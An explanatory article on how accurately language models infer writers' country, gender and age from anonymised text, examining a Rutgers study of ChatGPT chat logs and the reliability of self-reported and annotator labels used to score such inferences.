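# How accurately language models guess country, gender and age, and how model size affects it

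## The task, its terms and a running example

Attribute inference means guessing a personal fact about a writer, such as age, gender or home country, from text that need not state it. People have always done this with letters and anonymous notes. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do it with any text they are given, although nobody trained them to. This matters most when a company or researcher deletes the names from a set of messages and treats the rest as safe to share. If a model can still work out roughly who the writers are, deleting the names protected them less than it seemed to. Researchers can measure how much less by giving a model text from writers whose attributes are already on record and counting how often it guesses correctly.

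*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the task with a comment on an online forum, under a post about commuting. The writer complains of a nasty intersection and adds, "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". The comment names no place, but Melbourne is the city best known for hook turns, in which a driver turns right from the far left lane to keep the middle of the road clear for trams. GPT-4, at the time OpenAI's strongest model, answered Melbourne and gave the hook turn as its reason. The guess is good but not certain, because cyclists make hook turns in many countries and a few other places allow them for cars. It works because the phrase is common in one place and rare nearly everywhere else. Most attribute inference relies on weaker clues of the same kind, such as a spelling, a currency, an exam or a hobby that turns up more often in one group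 than in another.

Guessing an author's traits from text, which computational linguists call author profiling, is much older than language models. Argamon, Koppel and colleagues described a method in *Automatically profiling the author of an anonymous text* (2009), and the users they had in mind included police with an anonymous text and a list of suspects. They collected documents by known authors, labelled each by the author's group, and trained a classifier on content (what the text is about) and style (how the author writes). The field later ran public contests. *Overview of the author profiling task at PAN 2013*, by Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, describes one in which 21 participants tried to identify age and gender from anonymous texts. Most of the work was limited to these two traits because every system had to learn from labelled texts, which were scarce.

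Staab and colleagues turned this into a privacy question by dropping the training step. In their set-up, an adversary puts a person's text into a fixed prompt, sends it to an off-the-shelf model and gets back a list of attribute-value pairs. The model sees only the text *t*, and its answer (*a*, *v*) is right when *v* = *uᵃ*, the true value of attribute *a* for user *u*. Anyone with access to a model can do this for any attribute, and the researchers estimate that it costs about a hundredth as much as human labelling and takes a 240th of the time. Until then, privacy research on language models had dealt mostly with memorisation, where a model repeats pieces of its training data. Memorisation threatens people whose data was in the training set, while inference threatens anyone whose text reaches a model afterwards. Attributes that look harmless individually can also identify people when combined,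 and a handful of them, such as location, gender and date of birth, is enough to single out half the population of the United States.

### Terms for models and for scores

A model's size here means its parameter count, the number of learned numerical weights in it, so an 8B model has eight billion weights. A model family is a set of models from one developer and one generation, built in a similar way at different sizes. Meta's Llama 2 family, for instance, includes a 7B and a 70B model. Models in the same family generally differ in fewer ways besides size than models from different developers do. Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits, so that the model needs less memory but loses some quality. A 70B model takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits, which is small enough to fit on a single large graphics card.

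Ground truth is the set of labels that a researcher treats as correct when scoring guesses. A label may be something the person reported in a survey (a self-reported label) or something a stranger concluded from reading the person's posts (an annotator label), and despite the name, either kind can be wrong.

Accuracy is the share of guesses that match the ground truth. It is the easiest score to understand and the easiest to misread, because a model can do well on it by favouring the largest group. Two further measures look at one group at a time. Precision is the share of the people whom the model placed in a group who truly belong there. Recall is the share of the people who truly belong to the group whom the model placed in it. F1 combines precision and recall into a single number, their harmonic mean:

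F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Weighted F1 averages the groups' F1 scores, weighting each by the group's size.

Suppose a model guesses the gender of 30 women and 70 men. It answers "female" 20 times and is right 15 times. Precision for women is 15/20, or 0.75. Recall is 15/30, or 0.50, because the model misses half of the women. Their F1 is 0.60. For men, the model answers "male" 80 times and is right 65 times, which gives a precision of 0.81, a recall of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.87. Weighted F1 is 0.79 and accuracy is 0.80, so both overall scores look respectable despite the low recall for women.

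### The ChatGPT histories

The running example is a Rutgers University study, *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026). Chat logs are now of use to many people outside the company that runs the chatbot. Researchers receive them, courts order companies to keep them, and advertisers want them. Whoever shares the logs usually removes names, places and other explicit identifiers first and assumes that this is enough to protect users' privacy. The study tested that assumption on real chat histories.

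The histories came from 1,057 ChatGPT users: 456 in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan. The researchers recruited them through Clickworker, an online platform that pays people for small tasks. Each user donated a complete history and answered a short demographic survey, and the survey answers are the ground truth. There were 698 men and 359 women. Most users were young, with 813 under 35 and only 59 aged 45 or older.

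Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, describe what appears to be the same donation drive, with 1,252 donors before any selection. They collected the data between December 2025 and February 2026. Participants downloaded their history with OpenAI's export function, and a script on their computers removed names and email addresses before the upload. The median donor had 60 conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella acknowledge that this is a convenience sample of digitally literate people who do paid micro-work online and were willing to share their chats for money. It does not represent the population of any of the four countries, and a score obtained on it may not carry over to other groups, such as retired schoolteachers in Recife.

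Before asking a model to guess users' attributes, Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which users described themselves. They instructed a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to flag statements such as "I am 25", "As a mother" or "As an Indian", and to let through ordinary questions such as how to pay off a loan. Because the instructions concern self-identification, a question about renting a flat in Lagos would probably pass. The filter also leaves in messages written in Portuguese, which nearly reveal which of the four countries the user lives in. Zaman and Garimella acknowledge this. They attribute most of the correct guesses to real markers that survive the filter, such as language, currency, or questions about an Indian entrance exam. Where such markers are weak, they say, the model relies on stereotypes, such as associating Linux with men and fluent English with Americans. "Attribute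 inference" in this study therefore includes guesses based on nearly explicit evidence as well as guesses based on weak hints.

The guessing model then received what was left of each history and answered three questions, one per prompt. It could name any country in the world, but had to choose between male and female for gender and among four brackets for age (18–24, 25–34, 35–44 and 45 or over). The main analysis deliberately used Llama-3.3-70B as both filter and guesser, so that the model guessed only from messages it had already classified as free of self-description. Across the whole cohort it reached a weighted F1 of 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket.

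### The four-model table

Why that model? Zaman and Garimella had tried four candidates, all of them models whose weights anyone can download, and all in 4-bit form. They drew 100 predictions at random for each attribute, and one of the two authors checked the predictions against the Clickworker survey. The accuracies in the current version of the paper, dated November 2026, are these:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Country | Gender | Age bracket |
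|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | Meta | 8B | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-Nemo | Mistral | 12B | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 32B | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.3 | Meta | 70B | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

Accuracy rises with each step up in model size for all three attributes. From the smallest model to the largest, it increases by 15 points for country, 14 for gender and 13 for age. This suggests that models with more parameters guess better, but the pattern may not be a general rule.

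But the table is in an appendix, and the researchers used it to choose one model that could run their filter, sort disclosures into categories and make the demographic guesses. It is adequate for that, because they would have lost little by picking the runner-up if the two models were equally good. Using the same twelve numbers to learn how model size affects attribute inference demands much more of them. The numbers also don't show the limit of what models can do, since all four candidates date from 2024 or 2025 and the study tested no closed commercial model.

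There is also the matter of which table. The first version of the paper, from May 2026, has the same four models, the same 4-bit form and the same survey labels, and quite different accuracies:

| Accuracy in the May 2026 version | 8B | 12B | 32B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Age bracket | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

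The country figures moved by two to four points between versions. The gender figures fell by 17 to 19 points and the age figures by 30 to 38. The ranking changed as well. In May the 12B model did worse on age than the 8B model, and the 32B model only drew level with it, so for that attribute the steady climb with size did not exist. (The May text also puts the winner's lead at seven points or more on every attribute, though for gender the table has six.)

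The most likely explanation is how the researchers scored the guesses in May. They showed the model the first 5% of a user's history, then the first 10%, and so on up to the whole, stopping as soon as a guess matched the survey and scoring that guess. A user therefore counted as a failure only if the model was wrong at all twenty steps. A model that picked one of the four age brackets at random would be right 25% of the time with a single guess, but at least one of twenty independent guesses would be right 99.7% of the time (1 − 0.75²⁰). Real guesses about overlapping stretches of the same history are far from independent, so the scoring must have raised accuracy by less than this, but it can't have lowered it. Nobody could use this procedure on a stranger, because they would need to know the answer to know when to stop.

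In the May version, Zaman and Garimella did not say whether the 100 checked predictions came from this procedure, but the changes between the May and November versions suggest that they did. The weighted F1 for the whole cohort fell from 0.84 to 0.51 for age and from 0.90 to 0.76 for gender but barely changed for country, and the small table shifted in the same way. The November figures are the ones to use. The study's accuracies of 0.94 for gender and 0.85 for age come from the May version.

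The researchers also changed their account of the cohort. In May they wrote that they had kept only users with no flagged message in their history. That is hard to believe if the 1,057 users came from a pool of about 1,252, because more than a third of all messages in the corpus contained some personal information. In November they wrote that they had removed the flagged messages and kept the users, which is far more plausible. The source of the labels is the same in both versions.

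### Three questions about the table

The labels may be wrong, because participants reported their own details and were paid to take part. A participant may understate their age or share an account with a brother. Wrong labels cause some correct guesses to be marked wrong and occasionally cause mistakes to be marked correct, so they distort every figure in the table and can obscure differences between models. The manual check does not solve this, because the author who did it compared the model's answer with the survey's answer and had no independent way of knowing whether the survey was correct.

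The differences between models may partly reflect which users were sampled. Each attribute was tested on 100 cases, so a difference of 0.01 in the table is one person. Llama-3.3 70B guessed correctly for six more people than Qwen3 32B on country, and for five more each on gender and age. A different random hundred would have given somewhat different numbers, and a typical hundred from this cohort includes only five or six people aged 45 or over. According to the May text, 100 inputs were randomly sampled for each combination of task and model, which could mean that all four models shared one sample or that each had its own. If the samples were separate, part of the gap between two models may come from one of them having drawn easier people. About two thirds of the cohort are men, so answering "male" every time would be right about 66% of the time, more often than the 8B model was.

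The table doesn't establish whether size causes the differences in accuracy, because no two models in it differ only in parameter count. The four models come from three developers. The only two from the same developer, the smallest and the largest, belong to different releases, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, and Meta changed the training between them. Qwen3 32B may beat Mistral-Nemo 12B because it is larger, because it is newer, or because Alibaba trained it on different text.

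## Labels that people report about themselves

The simplest way to find out a writer's age, gender or where they live is to ask. The label then doesn't depend on what they wrote, so if a woman's messages contain no hint of her gender, a model that guesses she is a man is still wrong. But researchers have to take participants' word for it, and in most paid studies the participants are strangers recruited through a website.

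Zaman and Garimella took country and age from their survey of ChatGPT users, which was open only to people living in one of the four countries. The source of the gender labels is less clear. Zaman and Garimella attribute them to the survey in one place and to the records of the platform, Clickworker, in another, while Roy Chowdhury and Garimella write that participants gave their age and gender when they registered. The only options were male and female, because Clickworker's records had no others. Non-binary users had to pick one or not take part, and there is no way to tell from the data how many did either. The pay is described both as more than the local minimum wage and as Clickworker's standard rate, which may both be true.

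People often call labels like these "human-annotated", which is misleading, because donors reported their own details in a survey and no annotator inferred them from the messages. Zaman and Garimella's term, "survey-verified", is closer, although nobody checked the survey answers. Anyone comparing two published figures needs to know which kind of label each one uses, because accuracy against annotators measures how often a model's guesses match other readers' judgments, rather than what the writers reported about themselves.

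Researchers can also ask people about themselves after the model has guessed. In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson recruited people through Prolific, another platform for paid studies, and had them post and comment on a simulated social network. A language model then wrote a report on each person's likely attributes, and the participants rated its accuracy. This method is convenient, but seeing the guess first can influence the rating. People may well agree with a flattering description of their personality, though few will accept a wrong guess about their age.

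Even a truthful age label can be wrong for older messages. A donor who was 25 in February 2026 was 21 or 22 in December 2022, when the oldest chats in the Rutgers collection begin. The survey puts this donor in the 25–34 bracket, so a model that guesses "18–24" from only the early messages is counted as wrong, even though the donor was in that bracket when writing them.

### When paid participants misreport

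How often paid participants lie about who they are depends mostly on whether they gain anything by it. Wessling, Huber and Netzer tested this in *MTurk Character Misrepresentation* (2017) on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They first asked 1,108 American workers about themselves in a series of surveys in which no answer earned more than another. Later they invited the same workers to paid studies open only to people with a certain trait, and counted how many of those who got in had changed their earlier answer. Control groups answered the same question again with no entry condition.

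| Condition for entry | Panel members who met it in the first surveys | Paid participants who had changed their answer to meet it | Changed their answer with nothing to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 50 or over | 13% | 43% | 0% |
| Female | 49% | 25% | 0% |
| Raised Catholic | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| Owns a kayak | 7% | 83% | 4% |

The gender test is the most convincing of these because Wessling and colleagues randomly assigned workers to a "women only" version or an open one, and ran both at the same time. A quarter of the 141 people in the "women only" version had earlier said they were men, while none of the 154 in the open version changed their gender. In the study for people aged 50 or over, those who falsely claimed to qualify were 33 on average.

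These percentages are shares of the people who got in, so they are weak evidence of how many workers lie. Wessling and colleagues also divide each percentage by the share of the panel that did not qualify, which gives 49% for age, and describe the result as the rate of deceit among people who had the chance. That description is too strong, because the calculation leaves out everyone under 50 who saw the invitation and honestly ignored it.

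When a study recruits from a rare group, impostors can outnumber genuine participants even if few people lie. Suppose 1,000 workers see a study for people over 60, and 20 of them qualify. If all 20 take part and 5% of the other 980 lie to get in, the study has 49 impostors and 20 genuine participants. *Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) reports this pattern in four Mechanical Turk studies, where most answers to the screening questions were honest but most of the participants could still be impostors. Hiding the entry condition only partly helps, because some workers inferred it from being turned away and tried again.

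The problem goes beyond one platform. University of Pennsylvania researchers offered people money for a survey open only to those with a particular flu vaccination status, and between 10% and 23% misled the researchers about their status, according to Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie*.

This is fairly reassuring about the Rutgers labels for age and gender. Donors had no obvious reason to lie about either, because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella set no quotas for them, so the relevant figures are the zeros in the last column. Zero changes among about 150 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. But consistent answers can still be false, since a worker who understated their age by five years when opening the account will probably do the same in every survey.

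Chat histories are also reliable because donors wrote them before the study asked about their identity. If a study screens people first and then asks them to write something, an impostor may write in character. Wessling and colleagues found, for example, that men posing as women liked a pink phone case more than the women did. A model that relies on stereotypes will then predict the impostor's false label.

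#### Country, shared accounts and AI-written answers

Country is different because it determined who could take part. In August 2018, Ahler, Roush and Sood (2021), in *The micro-task market for lemons*, ran a Mechanical Turk survey that was open only to workers in the United States. They recorded IP addresses, which show roughly where an internet connection is. Of 1,991 responses, 125 (6%) came from abroad, about a third of them from Venezuela. Ahler and colleagues suspect that people abroad were using accounts opened with American credit cards. About 16% of the responses came from blacklisted addresses, which often belong to services that hide a user's location. Some Americans use these services for privacy, so a blacklisted address doesn't prove that a worker lied. By 2020 the number of suspicious addresses had fallen by almost half.

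These rates probably overstate the problem for the Rutgers study. Tasks for Americans attract outsiders because they pay well by Venezuelan standards, and tasks for residents of Pakistan are less attractive. A likelier source of error is people who have moved. For example, a Nigerian nurse who now lives in Manchester might still use her Nigerian account. If she asks ChatGPT about council tax and the model guesses "United Kingdom", the guess is counted as a mistake because the survey lists her under Nigeria. In one run, Zaman and Garimella's model named a country outside the study's four 124 times, and 113 of those answers were the United States or the United Kingdom. They blame the model's stereotypes, which are probably the main cause, but a few of these guesses could be correct.

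Shared accounts are harder to count. About 5% of the responses that Ahler and colleagues collected came from an address that appeared more than once. They think this was more likely due to individuals using several accounts to get paid twice than to housemates. With chat histories, several people can also share one account, as when a family uses one ChatGPT login and one member fills in the survey. The label is then wrong for what the others wrote. ChatGPT users also paste in other people's words, such as a client's email or a friend's essay, and the model may treat these as the donor's own.

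Some participants don't answer seriously. In the same 2018 survey, about 9% of respondents said they were blind or had impaired vision, about three times the rate in the population, and 5.5% said they were deaf, about 14.5 times the rate. Ahler and colleagues classified roughly 6% of respondents as likely trolls, and by 2020 that share had more than tripled.

Participants can now also have a chatbot fill in a survey for them. This saves little effort when the survey asks only for age, gender and country, so it is a small threat to these labels. The threat is much bigger for studies that pay people to write new text, because participants may describe themselves correctly but submit text that a chatbot wrote. Months of chat history are harder to fake, and Zaman and Garimella excluded anyone with ten messages or fewer, which removes accounts opened just to collect the payment.

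### Labels taken from what people post

Many people state their age or gender online, and a program can collect thousands of these statements without a slow, expensive survey. *RedDust* (Tigunova, Yates and colleagues, 2020) collected them from posts written between 2006 and 2018 on the discussion site Reddit. It labels about 55,000 users by gender and 122,000 by age, as well as others by family status, profession and hobby. It has no labels for location.

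The program looks for fixed patterns, such as "I am" or "I'm" followed by "a mother" or "a man" for gender. For age, it looks for "I was born in" followed by a year, and subtracts that year from the year of the post. Reddit users who ask for relationship advice often put their age and gender in brackets, as in "I [35m]" for a 35-year-old man. For gender, Tigunova and colleagues also used flairs, the small tags that some Reddit forums let users attach to their names.

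Most of the work is avoiding false matches. To exclude statements like "I am 6 feet tall", the program accepts a bare "I am" plus a number as an age only when punctuation or a word such as "and" follows. Tigunova and colleagues discarded posts from gaming and fantasy forums, where "I am a priest" usually describes a character, and posts with quotation marks, where the speaker may be someone else. They also dropped users who gave conflicting answers about gender, age or family status, and excluded ages below 10 or above 100. Some false matches remain, such as "I am a boy scout".

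They then asked three people whether the labels on 50 posts for each attribute matched what the users had written. The labels matched in 96% of cases for gender and 100% for age. This shows that the program extracts users' statements accurately, but not that the statements are true. A user who jokes about being 99 still counts as correctly labelled, because the post contains that number. When Yu and colleagues used RedDust to test models, they found users labelled as 99 who were discussing the video game Minecraft, and removed them by hand.

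Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings*, built a similar collection from Reddit that includes location. Their program searched for phrases such as "I live in" and "I am from", though the second is a poor guide to where someone lives now. They checked the labels of 100 users by hand and found 94% accuracy for location and gender and 96% for age. Age has only two values, split at 30, and location has only six, including "Asia" and "Europe", so confusing India with Pakistan would not count as an error. Location was also unknown for 83% of the users with at least two known attributes, so the 94% for location may rest on far fewer than 100 labels.

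When labels come from people's own posts, the researcher has to remove the post that states the label before showing the rest to a model. A person who writes "I'm 26F" in one post has probably given the same information in others, in words that the search patterns miss. If those posts stay in, the model can read the answer instead of inferring it. Surveys avoid this problem because they collect labels separately from the text.

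People who announce their age and gender also differ from those who don't. Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2024), in *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender*, searched for tags such as "F26" near words like "I" in a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They could identify the writer's age and gender in only 15.6% of posts, and women had written 65% of the posts they kept. The Reddit users whom Welch and colleagues labelled were mostly young men in the United States. The choice of forum and search pattern evidently greatly affects who is in the sample.

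### What wrong labels do to a score

It is possible to work out how much label errors distort accuracy, provided that they are random. Take an attribute with two values. Let *a* be the probability that the model guesses the true value and *e* the probability that the label is wrong, and assume that one has no bearing on the other. The guess matches the label in two situations. Either both are right, with probability *a*(1 − *e*), or both are wrong, with probability (1 − *a*)*e*, because with only two values two wrong answers must be the same. The measured accuracy *m* is the sum:

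*m* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If the model is right 80% of the time and 5% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is *m* = 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77. The model loses four points for correct guesses that don't match a wrong label and gains one for mistakes that do. A perfect model would score 95% with these labels.

Solving for *a* gives the correction:

*a* = (*m* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

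The same equation shows that random label error multiplies the accuracy gap between any two models by 1 − 2*e*, which is 0.9 when 5% of the labels are wrong. The four-model table has a gap of 14 points on gender between the smallest model and the largest, so at that error rate the true gap would be nearly 16. As long as the error rate is below 50%, random label error makes models look more alike than they are but doesn't change their order on average. At 50%, the labels contain no information and the formula can't recover the true gap.

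With more than two values, two wrong answers need not agree. Suppose there are *K* values and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 false ones. Then a wrong guess matches a wrong label only one time in *K* − 1:

*m* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* / (*K* − 1)

*a* = (*m* − *e*/(*K* − 1)) / (1 − *eK*/(*K* − 1))

For country, where the model can name any place in the world, *K* is so large that the correction is practically *m*/(1 − *e*). Applied to the 70B model's accuracies, the formulas give these true values:

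| Attribute | Measured accuracy | If 2% of labels are wrong | If 5% are wrong | If 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

A plausible rate of label error doesn't explain why age is so much harder to guess than country. Even if one label in ten were wrong, the model would still get the age bracket right only 55% of the time.

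The weak point is the assumption that label errors and model errors are independent. For the model that is right 80% of the time, with 5% of labels wrong, measured accuracy falls to 75% if the model guesses correctly for everyone with a wrong label, and rises to 85%, above its true accuracy, if it guesses wrong for all of them. Age errors could easily inflate accuracy in this way. A man of 37 who says he is 34 may also write like a younger man, and a model that places him in the 25–34 bracket is wrongly scored as correct. Shared errors are a greater risk when annotators supply the labels, since they read the same text as the model.

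The correction also needs a value for *e*, which can't be estimated from the scores. Researchers can ask for a year of birth at the start of a survey and an age at the end, or compare the survey with the platform's records. Both methods catch careless answers but miss consistent lies. Asking for proof is better, but few people will give it. One of Wessling's co-authors asked for Mechanical Turk workers who had written more than ten reviews on Yelp. Almost 900 started the study, and all but 33 dropped out when asked for a screenshot.

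The overall error rate can also be low when the rate in a small group is much higher. If 1% of the roughly 1,000 younger Rutgers users were mislabelled as 45 or over, they would be about ten of the 59 users with that label, or a sixth. The model placed none of the 59 correctly, but false labels can't explain that. Even if 43% of the 59 labels were false, the rate in the study for people over 50, the model would still have missed more than 30 people who really were 45 or over.

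### Who is missing

No formula can correct for people missing from the sample. Zaman and Garimella acknowledge that the Rutgers donors are young, digitally literate and more fluent in English than the populations of their countries. According to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, many are college students, and a smaller share have salaried office jobs than among adults in general. People who reach AI only through WhatsApp or a search engine are absent because taking part required a ChatGPT export.

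Among the 1,252 donors, 55% of the Brazilians were women, but only 23% of the Indians and 24% of the Pakistanis (50 women). The median age was 24 in Pakistan and 32 in Brazil. A gender score for the whole group therefore depends heavily on how well the model recognises young men in South Asia.

Reddit collections also have gaps. RedDust includes only users with between 10 and 100 posts, so it leaves out the most prolific writers and those who rarely post. Welch and colleagues point out that people who don't want to be identified are less likely to state their gender or age. Attribute inference matters most for these people, but a method that relies on voluntary disclosure can't test how well a model would do on them.

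Zaman and Garimella suggest that their sample may be easier to profile than the general population. That is plausible for age, since the model did best on the youngest users and failed completely on the oldest. For country, the sample may instead be harder to profile, because fluent English led the model to wrong guesses, while Portuguese helped it guess correctly. The country of a Pakistani shopkeeper who writes to ChatGPT in Urdu would probably be easier to guess than that of the English-speaking students who make up much of the sample.

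## Labels assigned by other readers

Many texts come from people whom nobody can survey, such as the owners of old forum accounts. Annotators can label these texts for any attribute that a reader can form an opinion about. But the same clues can mislead both the annotators and the model.

### How well people guess

Several experiments have measured how often readers guess wrong by asking them about writers whose details the researchers already knew. Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014), in *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, used an online game. Players read 20 to 40 tweets by a Dutch Twitter user and guessed the person's gender and age. In summer 2013 they made about 42,000 usable guesses about 200 users. Players who made at least seven guesses were right about gender 71% of the time on average. A majority vote of all players was right for 84% of users and wrong for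 the other 32. One 16-year-old boy wrote "lalaloveya" and used heart symbols, and 77% of the 181 players who judged him thought he was a girl. He mostly talked to female friends on Twitter and may have picked up their style.

The true labels in this game also came from annotators, who had seen far more than the players, including Facebook and LinkedIn pages. *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text* (Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) used self-reported labels instead, with gender taken from users' other public profiles and age from a survey. Mechanical Turk workers read 20 English tweets at a time, and nine workers judged each user. Across 2,607 users, a single reader guessed gender correctly 75.7% of the time, and the majority of the nine was right for 85.8% of users.

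Age was much harder to guess. For 826 users of known age, a single reader's guess was off by 7.3 years on average. Guessing the sample's mean age for everyone would have produced an average error of 8.6 years, so reading the tweets helped only a little. Averaging the nine guesses reduced the error to about 6 years. In both studies readers underestimated older users' ages, and the error grew with age. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people between 30 and 55 write in the most standard way because their workplaces expect it, which leaves few clues to their age.

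The model in the Rutgers study placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. If strangers had labelled those chat histories, they would probably have put many of the 59 in a younger bracket too, and some of the model's mistakes would then have counted as correct.

In *The Effects of Gender Signals and Performance in Online Product Reviews*, Sikdar, Sachdeva and colleagues (2020) gave three volunteers the text of 300 Amazon reviews. The volunteers labelled each reviewer "definitely male", "probably male", "probably female" or "definitely female", and the researchers compared the majority answer with the gender that the reviewer's user name suggested. The two matched for 83% of the 245 reviews that had a majority answer. On the other 55 reviews (18.3%), all three volunteers chose different options. Because every option was either male or female, two of the three still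 leaned towards the same gender, so Sikdar and colleagues overstate the disagreement when they describe these cases as a failure to agree on the author's gender.

### What agreement between readers measures

Researchers who have no better label to check against usually report how often readers agree. The raw percentage is hard to interpret because readers who guess at random also agree sometimes. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

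κ = (*P* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*)

Here *P* is the share of pairs of readers who gave the same answer, and *Pₑ* is the share that would do so by chance, given how common each answer is. Kappa is 1 when all readers agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. In the experiment by Flekova and colleagues, 70% of pairs agreed on gender. With two about equally common answers, 50% would agree by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. Six people who judged 500 Amazon user names for Sikdar and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.81. A first name indicates gender much more clearly than 20 tweets do, and a program had already matched each of those names to a gender.

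Readers can agree closely and still be wrong. A majority vote removes mistakes that readers make independently, but keeps those that most of them share. If each of nine readers had a 75.7% chance of being right about any user, regardless of what the others answered, the majority would be right for about 96% of users. The real figure was 85.8%, because readers tended to be wrong about the same users. Accuracy rose sharply from one reader to three, slightly from three to five, and hardly at all after that, though extra votes still make a label more stable. The Dutch game had about 210 guesses per user, and the majority was still wrong for 16% of users.

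Agreement also depends on what the readers see. In *Not Judging a User by Their Cover*, Jiang and Vosoughi (2020) showed paid workers the same 100 Twitter profiles in three versions, with text only, pictures only, or both. Five workers judged each version. Their agreement on gender differed significantly when they saw only text, but their agreement on age and race did not. The users' real demographics were unknown, so the experiment can't establish which version gave better labels. A kappa from readers who saw profile pictures is therefore weak evidence about labels based on text alone.

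### When readers and the model make the same mistake

Suppose 50 women and 50 men each write a text, and the annotators label ten of the women as men and everyone else correctly. If a model makes the same ten mistakes and no others, all its guesses match the labels, so its measured accuracy is 100% although its true accuracy is 90%. Its measured recall for women is also 100%, although it recognised only 40 of the 50.

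A better model that identified all 100 writers correctly would disagree with ten labels and score 90%. The worse model would therefore rank first, which doesn't happen on average when label errors are independent. Comparing a small model with a large one on annotator labels could produce the same reversal.

The two Twitter studies make it possible to measure the effect, because the researchers also ran simple word-based classifiers on the same users:

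| Gender | Nguyen and colleagues, 200 users | Flekova and colleagues, 2,607 users |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' majority matches the true label | 84% | 86% |
| Classifier matches the true label | 69% | 83% |
| Classifier matches the readers' majority | 74% | 86% |
| Match with the majority if errors were unrelated | 63% | 74% |

Treating the readers' labels as the ground truth would raise the measured accuracy of both classifiers, by five points in the first study and about three in the second. In the Dutch game, the crowd and the classifier were both wrong about 21 users, compared with about ten expected if their errors were independent. Correcting for label errors as if they were independent would make the estimate worse here. With 16% of labels wrong, the correction raises the measured accuracy from 74% to 85%, while the true accuracy is 69%.

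These classifiers only counted words, and the effect may differ in size for large language models. But language models probably share readers' errors too, because they learn from text that people wrote and pick up many of the same associations. Flekova and colleagues found that readers mostly used stereotypes that were true on average but relied on them too heavily. Readers took sport, politics and business as stronger signs of a male writer than they were, and overestimated the age of people who wrote about politics or used longer words.

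In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) measured some of these associations. They collected 316 descriptions of physical features, such as "a chiseled jawline", and asked 304 people in the United States how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had each one. People associated 53% of the descriptions significantly more with one gender than with the others. The researchers then asked 16 language models the same questions. The correlation between a model's ratings and the average human rating ranged from 0.17 to 0.67, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. A typical model matched the average about as well as a single human rater did for women and non-binary people, but the match was weaker for men. The study didn't test guesses about real writers, but it suggests that the same descriptions will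 often mislead both models and annotators.

A small experiment on age has a similar result. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked which came from a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The boy had written formally, beginning "Happiness is a concept that has numerous interpretations". DeepSeek V4 attributed his answer to one of the adults in 38 of 42 trials, while Claude Fable 5 did so in 3 of 36. Human readers who associate formal writing with age might well make the same mistake as DeepSeek, and Claude's correct guesses would then be scored as wrong against their labels. The experiment can't show how common such cases are, because it used only three texts, which go against the stereotype by design.

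Shared mistakes may also be more common for one group. In the English Twitter study, the readers' majority vote was correct for 88% of the women and 84% of the men. A classifier that Flekova and colleagues trained on the readers' labels recognised 79% of the men in a new set of users, compared with 86% when trained on self-reported labels. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) found a similar gap when it compared readers' judgments of the emotion in a short text with the emotion the writer had reported. Readers were wrong about 27.8% of the time for men and 23.6% for women, and automatic classifiers also did worse on men's texts.

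### How the PersonalReddit labels were made

The best-known set of reader-assigned labels for testing language models is PersonalReddit, which Staab and colleagues built for their 2023 study. It contains 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. Two of the researchers spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles themselves to avoid giving personal data to contractors. They looked for eight attributes: age, gender, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status.

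The labellers had more information than the models. They saw the name of each comment's forum (subreddit) and automatic hints such as "Location: Houston" for someone who posted in the Houston forum. They could also use ordinary search engines for the harder cases, but not language models. The forum name was essential for 51 labels. This extra information is a strength, because a labeller who knows that a comment comes from a women's forum is less likely to repeat a mistake that the text alone would cause.

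For every label, the researchers recorded two scores from 1 to 5. Certainty is how sure the labeller was, where 3 means "quite certain". Hardness is how much work the labeller had to do:

| Hardness | What the labeller needed | Example of a clue | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only to read a direct statement | "I am 19 years old" | 311 |
| 2 | A simple inference | A mention of "my wife" | 561 |
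| 3 | Some additional reasoning | Finishing high school five years ago | 223 |
| 4 | A web search | The name of a local place to eat ice cream | 66 |
| 5 | A search and considerable effort | A street intersection that could be in several cities | 23 |

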